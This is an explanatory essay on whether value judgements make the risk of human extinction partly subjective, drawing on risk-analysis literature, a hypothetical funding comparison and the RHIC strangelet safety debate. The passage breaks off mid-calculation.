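# Whether the value judgements inside a risk estimate make the risk of human extinction partly subjective

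## What do "objective" and "subjective" mean when said of a risk?

Human extinction is the death of all human beings. Researchers try to estimate how likely it is, whether from an asteroid, a war, an epidemic or a new technology, and governments and charities have to decide how much effort to devote to preventing it, given everything else they could do. Both tasks may involve value judgements, which are judgements that something is good, bad, or better or worse than something else, in a moral or practical sense. A claim is value-laden if it rests in part on at least one such judgement, stated or unstated. Some people conclude that the risk of extinction is partly subjective. One argument for that conclusion, the weighing argument, is that people use their values to weigh the risk against other concerns, so its importance is partly subjective even if its probability is not.

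Few of the words in that argument have one settled meaning. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it clearly. The society's *SRA Glossary* (2020) still treats agreement on a single set of definitions as unrealistic.

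Suppose an old earth dam stands above a village. Engineers estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in the coming year, and they expect a failure to kill 100 people.

### Senses of the word "risk"

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five technical senses of "risk" in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), and all five apply to the dam.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. A flood is one of the risks of living in the village.
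2. The cause of such an event. The dam's cracked spillway is a risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk of failure this year is 1 in 1,000.
4. The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. The risk is 0.1 deaths a year.
5. The fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. A village council that knows the figure of 1 in 1,000 decides "under risk"; a council with no figure decides "under uncertainty".

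Engineers mostly use "risk" to mean either probability or expected loss (the "expectation value"), according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004). Both usages are still current. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) allows "risk" to mean the probability of a failure alone, or the probability together with the consequences. Expected loss entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report on nuclear accidents, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct meaning of "risk".

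If L is the loss and E the event that causes it, then E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], where the last term is the average loss if the event happens. Suppose a breach by day would kill 20 villagers, a breach by night would kill 180, and the two are equally likely. The average is 100 deaths, and multiplying it by the 1/1,000 probability of a breach gives the 0.1 expected deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same identity to extinction and adds the condition that losses from other causes need a separate entry in the sum.

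Risk as expected loss, unlike risk as probability, includes a measure of how bad the flood would be, and somebody has to choose that measure. Suppose that a bend in the village road has a 1 in 10 probability of killing one person this year. Its expected loss is 0.1 deaths, the same as the dam's. If we count destroyed villages instead of deaths, the dam's expected loss is a thousandth of a village and the bend's is zero, though nothing about the dam or the road has changed. Anyone can check the number of deaths, but the decision to count deaths, and to count each one equally, is a value judgement. Studies of risk perception nevertheless call expected loss the "objective risk", as Hansson observes, and compare it with the "subjective risk" that members of the public report.

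Multiplying probability by consequence can also be disputed. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1 in 1,000 risk that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 risk that ten people will die. The expected losses are equal, but there are moral reasons for treating one as more serious, and advocates of precaution give priority to the large, improbable accident. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had already called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading. They preferred "probability and consequence", and wanted analysts to report a curve showing the probability of each level of damage or worse, because a single number loses most of that information.

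### Chance and credence

The figure of 1 in 1,000 can be a chance or a credence. A chance is a feature of the world, such as a physical tendency or a long-run frequency (one in 1,000 dams built like this one fails each year). A credence is a person's degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick use a lottery basket to give credences a fixed scale. An engineer whose credence in failure is 1 in 1,000 is as confident that the dam will fail as they would be that a blindfolded person will draw a particular coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

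Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), adds a further concept, the degree to which evidence supports a claim regardless of what anyone believes. He also explains why frequencies stop being useful in the cases that worry people most. This dam will either fail next year or stand, so its own frequency of failure for the year will be 1 or 0. We can compare it with other dams, but earth dams, dams of the same age and dams with cracked spillways may all have different records, and no rule determines which group is the right one. Extinction is harder still, since it can happen only once and we have no record of other humanities. It may have a chance in the sense of a physical tendency, but a number that someone gives for it will in practice express a credence.

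When engineers have no record of failures, they often build an estimate from the probabilities that individual parts will fail, and this also takes judgement. If each of two spillway gates has a 1 in 500 probability of jamming in a given year, the probability that both jam is 1 in 250,000, but only if the two failures are independent, which they may not be. Hansson points out that faulty maintenance can disable two safety valves at once, and that in practice no analyst can find every such link.

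How does anyone measure a degree of belief? The traditional method uses bets. A person's credence in an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which that person would either buy or sell a bet on it. Disasters suit the method badly. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, that the world would end, for a payout of a million pounds that he could hardly have enjoyed. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a more general route, through preferences. If someone is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false, then

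P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u measures how much the person wants each outcome. Take a farmer below the dam who values keeping her field through the year at 10, losing it to a flood at 0, and selling it today at 9. If she cannot decide between selling and staying, her credence that the dam will hold is 9/10. A neighbour with ten times as much at stake, undecided at ten times the price, has the same credence. The size of the stakes cancels out, which is why a credence can be read from what people want without being a measure of how much they want it. The separation has its critics, and Ramsey himself compared one difficulty in the betting method to telling apart two forces that act together.

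Bayesians treat probabilities as credences and revise them by a fixed rule when they get new evidence, but they disagree about how much freedom a rational believer has. Bruno de Finetti held the permissive view that any credences are rational if they obey the laws of probability and the rule for revision. Two engineers could then study the same survey of the dam, reach different figures and both be rational. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely settles the figure. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Kaplan and Garrick quote, held a strict version of this view. He thought a probability is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, yet objective because two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same one. Kaplan therefore thought the label "subjective probability" misleading and preferred "evidence-based". Jaynes's claim is contested, but de Finetti's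 view does not make probabilities depend on values either, since the two engineers need not differ about what is good or bad.

### Two senses of "subjective"

Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said there was a great deal. They conclude that risk is subjective because it depends on who is looking. But only knowledge varies in this story, since neither the man nor his neighbours wanted him to be bitten.

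In *Searle vs Lawson*, the philosopher John Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective". Pains and itches are subjective in their mode of existence, because they exist only when someone experiences them. The claim that Rembrandt was the greatest painter ever is subjective in another sense, because it is a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can settle as a matter of fact whether he was born in 1606. Every statement comes from some subject's point of view, but that does not make every statement a matter of opinion.

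A credence is subjective in that it belongs to a believer. When people call the importance of a risk subjective, they mean that claims about it are attitude-dependent, which is to say true or false only relative to what some person or group cares about. Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a closely related contrast with a diamond. Whether the diamond is made of carbon doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but whether it is worth $1,000 does.

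The dam can illustrate each sense without the other. "I am 99.9 per cent sure that it will hold" reports a credence. An engineer who detests the dam's owner and one who draws a salary from the owner can both say it on the same evidence, and whether the dam holds does not depend on what either of them cares about. Now suppose that after a long drought the operators announce that they will release water tomorrow, and everyone is certain that they will. The farmer welcomes the water, but the family camping on the riverbank does not. "The release is unwelcome" is attitude-dependent, even though nobody is uncertain about the release. Hansson makes a similar observation about rain, which a tourist calls a risk and a farmer in a drought calls a chance, in the sense of an opportunity. He infers that risk is a fundamentally value-laden concept, since a risk is always of something unwanted.

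However, a value-laden claim need not be attitude-dependent. "It would be bad if a hundred villagers drowned" is a value judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some are true. Many would add that the claim about the villagers would be true even if nobody cared about them.

Writers on risk often conflate the two senses. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, accept that dangers are real but deny that "objective risk" exists. Part of their case is that an engineer's estimate of the risk of a nuclear accident depends on a theoretical model and on judgement about its inputs. This shows that the estimate is somebody's credence. They also cite coal mining, where between 1950 and 1970 accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal and rose slightly per employee.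 A government that needs the coal may prefer the first figure and a labour leader the second. Their concerns affect which figure they use, but both trends are matters of record. Evidence that an estimate relies on judgement is not evidence that it relies on values, or vice versa.

Psychologists' use of "subjective risk" has changed in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term often meant a person's estimate of the objective risk in the 1970s. Later it came to mean a person's overall sense of how serious a danger is, which also reflects factors such as whether people feel in control and whether the technology seems to tamper with nature. A villager's "subjective risk" from the dam could be a guess at the objective risk of 1 in 1,000, or it could include resentment that nobody asked the village before building it.

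Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, holds that risk involves both facts and values and has both objective and subjective components. He rejects the view that physical facts alone determine risk, and also the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, grants that every risk involves value judgements but argues for keeping objectivity as an ideal. Both positions are hard to assess without knowing which component of a risk is meant.

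### The parts of a statement about risk

"The dam is a serious risk" combines answers to four questions: which event, how probable, how bad, and how important beside other concerns.

People who seem to disagree about a probability may have different events in mind. If the dam has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing each year, independently of other years, its probability of failing at some point in fifty years is about 1 in 20. An engineer who quotes the first figure agrees with one who quotes the second. Two engineers may also give different figures because one means a breach that empties the reservoir and the other means an overflow that floods a few cellars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives this as one reason why estimates of extinction diverge, since they may assume different circumstances or endpoints.

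How bad an event would be is separate from how probable it is. Two villagers can accept all the engineers' figures and still disagree about whether losing a medieval church adds anything to the loss of a hundred lives. People can disagree far more about how bad extinction would be. The formula for expected loss includes the value of humanity's future but does not determine what that value is.

Importance is how much a risk should count against other concerns when people must give up attention, money or freedom to reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick ask what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, but they leave importance to the decision that the analysis serves. They write that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no better option offers the same benefits. Whether to repair the dam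 therefore depends on what else the money could do, such as straightening the bend in the road, where the expected loss is also 0.1 deaths.

A council will repair the dam if it ranks dangers by severity first, and straighten the road if it ranks them by probability first. Expected deaths alone give it no reason to prefer either job if the two cost the same and would work equally well. Legislators face the same choice. The European Union's AI Act describes risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that different readings of that word put different systems in the high-risk class.

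Disputes about whether the risk of extinction is subjective involve three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether the probability of extinction depends on values. Some philosophers think that an estimate of it can, because of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The second is whether the importance of extinction depends on values, as it does according to the weighing argument. If either depends on values, the third question is whether that is the same as being subjective, or whether the values themselves can be correct or mistaken.

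## How does the argument that the importance of extinction is partly subjective run?

People who make the weighing argument can grant that the probability of extinction doesn't depend on anyone's values. They think subjectivity enters at the next step, when somebody has to decide how much of a limited budget the risk deserves. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a fact about how probable extinction is.
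2. Money, attention and political effort are limited, so people must rank extinction against other concerns.
3. Nobody can make that ranking without value judgements.
4. People hold different values.
5. Therefore the importance of extinction is partly subjective.

"Subjective" in the last line means dependent on a person's attitudes. Importance is only partly subjective because of premise 1. If a person's values stay fixed and the probability of extinction rises, extinction becomes more important to that person, and someone who rightly puts the probability at zero has no reason to spend anything on preventing it.

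Someone who thinks that all probabilities are credences can read Premise 1 as the claim that the evidence supports the same probability of extinction, or the same range, whatever people care about. The premise does not require extinction to have a chance in the sense of a physical tendency.

### Two programmes

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. Programme X would cut the probability of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Since about 8 billion people are alive now, X would save 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives. This figure is an average, because X has a 1 in 1,000 probability of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Programme Y is a medical programme that would certainly save 5 million people.

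| What the government counts | Programme X | Programme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every present life equally | 8 million | 5 million |
| Present lives, with certain rescues counting double | 8 million | 10 million |
| Present lives equally, plus 80 billion future people | 88 million | 5 million |

X scores higher on the plain count. Y scores higher if a life that the government is certain to save counts double, and any weight above 1.6 would be enough. If future people count, X scores far higher. The figure of 80 billion is arbitrary, and the table ignores any descendants of the people whom Y saves, but a larger number of future people would widen the gap. In all three rows, the probability of extinction is 1 per cent without X and 0.9 per cent with it.

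An official may understand the odds and still give certain rescues double weight, because she thinks a government owes more to people it can definitely save than to people it will very probably not affect. A colleague may call this irrational and insist on counting expected lives, but they disagree about how to value a gamble.

Measuring a risk only by its probability and the number of deaths is also a moral position. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, argues against weighing total risks against total benefits, because this ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. In his example, a polluting factory in Sweden may bring the whole population an economic gain that exceeds the total harm to health, but its neighbours bear all of the harm and receive a small share of the gain. He proposes instead that everyone has a right, which other reasons can sometimes override, not to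 be put at risk by what others do. If he is correct, a 1 in 1,000 probability of extinction from an asteroid and the same probability from a laboratory's experiments could differ in importance, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

Premise 3 has exceptions. If a third programme would save the same 5 million people as Y and a million more, at the same cost and with no other drawback, anyone who cares at all about saving lives would prefer it to Y. People need contestable values to choose between two options when each is better by a different measure. Comparisons between preventing extinction and other good causes are nearly always like this, because work to prevent extinction offers a small probability of an enormous benefit.

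People also change their rankings for reasons that have little to do with values. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, retells a case from Howard Margolis, a critic of research on public fears. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, though experts believed the risk was small. When the parents learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, many of them turned against it. They had presumably cared about both safety and schooling all along, and had changed only their beliefs about what removal would involve. A dispute about how important extinction is could likewise come from different beliefs about what people would have to give up to prevent it, or whether prevention would work.

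### Versions of the argument in the literature

Hansson's 2010 article makes a broader claim than the weighing argument. He argues that the main task in studying risk is to identify the factual and evaluative components of a statement about risk and to understand how they combine. In the weighing argument's simple account, the probability is factual and values enter in the ranking. Hansson thinks values enter earlier, because risk itself is value-laden. On his view, this would be true even in a world with unlimited money, where nobody had to rank anything and premise 2 was false.

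Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, come closer to the weighing argument. They wrote after the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that the risk was speculative and that discussing it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides were often discussing different things. They distinguish evaluating a particular risk from the politics of risk, which includes who benefits when a risk is discussed and which other concerns then lose attention.

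For the first task they recommend a risk matrix, a chart that companies use to sort risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Two people could agree on both placements and still disagree about which risk should get the next million dollars. Once a risk has been placed, an organisation can still respond in four standard ways: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it.

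Sætra and Danaher draw the line in a slightly different place from the weighing argument. They count impact as part of evaluation, which they describe as objective, though they acknowledge that some people regard even the attempt to quantify risks as political. But saying that extinction has a greater impact than discrimination already involves judging how bad each is, so only the likelihood axis of their matrix corresponds to premise 1.

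They also give a reason to doubt premise 2. Warnings about extinction may crowd out other warnings if attention is scarce, but regulatory attention may turn out not to be so scarce, and the two camps could back one set of rules covering both kinds of harm. A legislature that can deal with both in a single law has less need to rank them. A government choosing whether to fund X or Y still has to rank them, because it cannot spend the same money on both.

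The evidence for premise 4 comes partly from the same dispute. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) compares the researchers whom others label "AI ethics" and "AI alignment", though it warns that both labels are stereotypes. It reports that the groups differ in values independently of how probable they think catastrophe is. Work on alignment mainly expresses utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. Work on ethics tends to express egalitarian or prioritarian values, which favour first helping those who bear the heaviest burdens. But the paper also describes how likely people think out-of-control AI is as arguably one of the root differences. We therefore can't tell from a low ranking of extinction alone whether somebody doubts that it will happen, cares more about something else, or both.

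### Whether there is an objective risk underneath

The weighing argument has the same structure as a common view of risk management, in which experts first assess a risk more or less objectively and other people then decide, subjectively, whether it is acceptable. Thompson (1990) questioned the philosophical basis of that view in *Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism*. Several social scientists go further and deny that there is any objective risk for the experts to measure.

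The best known of them is the psychologist Paul Slovic, co-author of the argument about coal mines, who also maintained in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that risk is socially constructed. In *The Risk Game*, he lists nine ways of expressing how deadly something is, including deaths per million people, deaths per facility and lost life expectancy. Each involves a judgement about which deaths matter more. Lost life expectancy gives more weight to the death of a child than to that of an old person, while a simple count treats them alike. He also asks whether fifty deaths in separate car accidents are as bad as fifty deaths in one plane crash. One can similarly ask whether extinction, in which 8 billion people die together, is worse than 8 billion deaths spread over a century.

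Slovic compares risk to a game. Games may have opponents, time limits or rules for winning, but no feature is common to all of them. He argues that people likewise describe risks by some mixture of probability, fairness, voluntariness and other attributes, none of which is essential. Whoever defines "risk" decides which option will look best, so he regards defining it as an exercise of power.

None of this conflicts with premise 1, which concerns only a probability, whereas Slovic is talking about risk in a broad sense that includes what people find unfair or dreadful. One experiment he describes shows the difference, because two groups were given the same odds but chose differently. Researchers asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. One group read how many patients survive for various periods (68 per cent are alive a year after surgery),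 and the other read how many die (32 per cent are dead). The share choosing radiation was 18 per cent in the first group and 44 per cent in the second, and physicians were as susceptible to the wording as everyone else.

The experiment is more of a problem for premise 3. The two groups are unlikely to have held different values, so the wording seems to have changed how people weighed the same outcomes. If a preference between programmes X and Y can shift because a pamphlet mentions "lives lost" instead of "lives saved", a person's ranking is poor evidence of what they value. The ranking may still be attitude-dependent, but the attitude could be a passing reaction to a phrase.

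The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a different problem, that the selection of risks is a social process. They made this argument in *How Can We Know the Risks We Face?* (1982) and developed it in a book, *Risk and Culture*. According to University of California Press's description of the book, most people cannot be aware of most dangers, so nobody can calculate the total risk, and people must somehow choose which dangers to guard against. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that total war had again become a popular cause in America only within the past year, after Douglas and Wildavsky had finished writing. Public concern can rise that quickly without a matching change in the danger. But even if a social process determines which dangers people notice, every danger could still have a probability, whether or not anyone notices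 it.

Adams (2016), in a handbook chapter also called *Risk and Culture*, makes the stronger claim that all risk is perceived, because risk refers to the future and the future exists only in the imagination. His own examples of asbestos and smoking count against this claim. He says that their risks were hidden until medical statisticians exposed them, over the resistance of the industries that profited. If those risks had existed only in people's perceptions, the statisticians would have had nothing to expose.

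Adams gives a better example, a road with fast traffic. Residents complain that it is dangerous, and the highway engineers show them a map with few or no accidents on it. The record is good partly because parents forbid their children to cross and old people are afraid to, so people's concerns have changed the accident rate. The probability of extinction must depend on values in the same way, since people who dread epidemics pay for vaccines and surveillance. But this dependence is an ordinary causal one. Burglaries also become less likely when people care enough about their belongings to lock the door, and this does not make the burglary rate a matter of opinion.

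The most serious challenge to premise 1 comes from experiments on "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, presented participants with a scientist who had elite credentials and varied the scientist's position on a disputed risk. Participants were substantially more likely to accept the scientist as an expert when that position was common among people who shared their cultural values. In a related survey, people with different cultural values disagreed about what most experts believe on climate change, nuclear waste and handguns. No group's answers matched the consensus reports of the US National Academy of Sciences more consistently than the others', so the bias was not limited to one group.

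Other researchers have questioned how much cultural values explain. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that such theories account for only a small part of the variation in how people perceive risks. Later experiments have mostly failed to support the prediction, which critics draw from the work, that telling people about a scientific consensus will polarise them further.

Slovic's surveys suggest something similar. He asked large numbers of people to rate hazards from "little or no risk" to "high risk", and white men gave lower ratings than white women or non-white people of either sex. The gap was due to about 30 per cent of the white men, who rated almost every risk very low. The other 70 per cent did not differ greatly from everybody else. The 30 per cent had more education and income and were more conservative. They were also more inclined to think that future generations could take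 care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies, an attitude that would matter a good deal in a choice between X and Y.

Sunstein replies that such ratings do not show what probabilities people have in mind. One person may rate pesticides 2 on a seven-point scale and another may rate them 5, although both think the lifetime risk of death is one in a million and differ only in how much that risk worries them. The scale combines probability and worry, which the weighing argument separates, so a difference in ratings cannot show that people disagree about the probability.

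He also points to plain mistakes. In one study, researchers told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. People greatly overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quieter ones such as strokes, asthma and diabetes. These answers count as mistakes only because there is a correct number for each cause, and the danger itself does not vary with people's perceptions of it.

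Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, later objected that Sunstein's work on public fears left out cultural cognition. The objection has more force for extinction than for strokes. Public health agencies can count deaths from strokes and correct a mistaken guess, but there is no such count for extinction, so an estimate distorted by its author's values could go uncorrected for a long time. Training does not remove the problem, since Slovic found that toxicologists working for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Valverde, in *The Cognitive Status of Risk*, describes Thompson's distinction between real risk, the risk that analysts observe and the risk that people perceive. Observed risk is a good guide to real risk for strokes, but analysts have little to observe for extinction, and premise 1 may be true without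 being much help to anyone who has to choose a programme.

Even so, rejecting premise 1 would be an odd way to resist the conclusion, because that premise limits the subjectivity to the weighing. Without an underlying fact, the importance of extinction would depend on attitudes even more than the weighing argument claims, and would no longer be only partly subjective. Anyone who wants to show that the importance of extinction is objective has to challenge the inference from premises 3 and 4 instead, as moral realists do when they reply that people can disagree about values because some of them are mistaken.

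### Whether the conclusion is trivial

None of the argument's premises is specific to extinction. They are just as plausible if "extinction" is replaced with "influenza" or "potholes", because every risk competes for limited money and every ranking of risks requires value judgements. A critic may therefore say that the conclusion is true but trivial, since it holds for any risk.

Even if the importance of every risk is partly subjective, saying so still rules out the view that the importance of extinction follows from its probability and the number of deaths alone. The Center for AI Safety's statement was about what should be a global priority, and no estimate of probability could establish that by itself.

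How much a comparison depends on values also differs greatly between cases. Suppose the government were choosing between Y and a second medical programme that would certainly save 4 million people of similar ages. Counting certain rescues double would double both totals and leave the order unchanged, and counting future people would probably not change it either. The choice between X and Y is far more sensitive to values. In the table, the ratio of X's total to Y's runs from 0.8 to 17.6, depending on the row. With 8 trillion future people in place of 80 billion, X would save about 8 billion expected lives and the ratio would be around 1,600. An error in the probability could also have a large effect, but here moral disagreement can change the ratio by a factor of 2,000 even when everybody accepts the same odds.

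The argument applies equally to other priorities, so it can't justify ranking extinction lower on the ground that its importance is "only subjective". By the same reasoning, the importance of saving the 5 million patients depends on values, and so does the decision to give certain rescues extra weight. Those who would fund Y have to defend their values against those who would fund X, and neither side can win by calling the other's priorities subjective.

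## How did physicists decide that a small chance of destroying the Earth was safe?

Programmes X and Y are invented, but physicists had a real dispute of the same kind around 2000, over an upper limit on the probability that an experiment would destroy the Earth. Some of them thought the limit showed that the experiment was safe, but a critic who assumed the same limit thought it was far too high.

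The experiment was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where gold nuclei collide at nearly the speed of light. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how the worry became public in 1999, when readers wrote to Scientific American, afraid that the machine would make a black hole. The magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. He ruled out black holes but added that the collisions might make particles called strangelets. He compared the fear about them to "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans. Wilczek thought such a disaster implausible, but journalists took an interest, and Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

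### The feared reaction

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Nobody had ever observed a strangelet. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the review committee (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) listed four conditions for a strangelet to be dangerous: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last for a while, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and the lump must have a negative charge.

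The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet in a laboratory wall would gather electrons and stay there, like an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus and absorb it. The larger lump would briefly be positive, but it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. The committee knew of nothing that would stop this process. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describe a strangelet that sinks to the centre of the Earth and keeps growing until, perhaps, it has consumed the planet and left a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

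In theory, all four conditions were unlikely to hold. Calculations suggested that strange matter would be positively charged and that small lumps of it would fall apart, and anything fragile is unlikely to form in a very hot collision. If the theory is right, the probability of disaster is zero. However, physicists cannot calculate how quarks behave precisely enough to be sure, so both groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory.

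### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei, so collisions like RHIC's have happened naturally for billions of years. Many happen on the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to block the rays. If these collisions often made dangerous strangelets, one would have consumed the Moon by now.

Busza and colleagues turned this into a number by comparing two counts. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) gold collisions in ten years. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the Moon has had the equivalent of about 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions at RHIC's energy, after an allowance for strangelets that would break up as they ploughed into the soil. Now suppose that dangerous strangelets are just common enough for the Moon to have produced one on average. RHIC would then produce, on average,

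(2 × 10¹¹) / (2 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻⁵

of a strangelet, which amounts to a 1 in 100,000 probability of disaster. If the probability were much higher than this, the Moon would probably not have survived.

Other assumptions give other limits. The committee expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies, and if iron collisions at those energies count, the limit falls to 2 in 100 billion. If the incoming nucleus has to be about as heavy as gold, the limit is 2 in a million. If it also has to arrive at RHIC's full energy, the Moon has had only about as many relevant collisions as RHIC would make in ten years, so its survival gives no limit.

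Dar and colleagues noticed another weakness. At RHIC two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. But a cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet it makes may move so fast that it breaks apart when it hits another nucleus. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet made there would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and it would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova.

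Let p be the probability that one gold collision makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that each star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and has existed for about 10¹⁰ years, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars in it each year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues thought that astronomers could not have overlooked a new kind of supernova that added half as many again, or 0.0025 a year. It follows that

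p < 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹.

With 200 billion collisions over ten years, the probability of disaster is below 2 in 100 million. Physicists also calculated a weaker limit, equivalent to about 2 in a million, in case a strangelet takes up to a billion years or so to consume a planet.

### Why a bound is not an estimate

Each of these figures is an upper bound, meaning that the probability is no higher than the number given, rather than an estimate of the probability itself. If nobody has seen a burglar in a street for a thousand nights, burglaries there are probably rarer than one every few hundred nights, but they may never happen at all. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who became the most detailed critic of the safety case, emphasises in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that all the two groups' evidence is consistent with a true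 risk of zero. He never argued that the collider was likely to destroy anything.

He did argue that a bound must pass a demanding test to reassure people without help from theory. We should ask whether we would go ahead if we knew that the probability was exactly as high as the bound allows. If not, we need some further reason to think the probability is lower.

A bound also depends on the assumptions behind it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways both arguments could fail. Gold collisions might make strangelets even if iron collisions do not, in which case the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe. Strangelets might also last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made at RHIC would then have time to start the reaction, while almost all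 of those made in space would decay before a star could form around them. These possibilities may be far-fetched, but to believe a bound of 2 in 100 million we have to be about that sure of its assumptions, and neither group had tried to show that anyone could be that sure.

Even the Moon calculation includes a choice about how much confidence to require. If the risk were at the bound of 1 in 100,000, the Moon would have produced one dangerous strangelet on average, but there would still have been a 37 per cent chance that it produced none. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. Someone who rules out a level of risk only when it would have given the Moon less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving has to accept a bound about three times higher.

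An older story shows what can happen when people take a number for an estimate. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed the question and found convincing physical reasons why it could not. They gave no probability. In 1959, however, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculation had come out slightly lower. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* agrees with Kent's version.)

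Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure, and in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the analysis could not produce a meaningful probability, because a bomb could not plausibly create the necessary conditions. So the figure is worthless as an estimate, though it may still be good evidence of how much risk Compton would tolerate. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and he apparently thought this was close to the most the war effort could justify. But Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such risk.

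### One bound and several verdicts

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The second claim is wrong, whatever anyone's values. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years. The evidence was therefore consistent with the collider being almost certain to destroy the Earth at some point in that time. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that the bound was 10⁸ times lower than it needed to be for safety. If the risk were 10⁸ times higher than the bound, the collider would probably destroy the Earth within about five years.

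Was the bound itself low enough? Kent began with the number of people who would die. About 6 billion people were alive, so the bound allowed

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120

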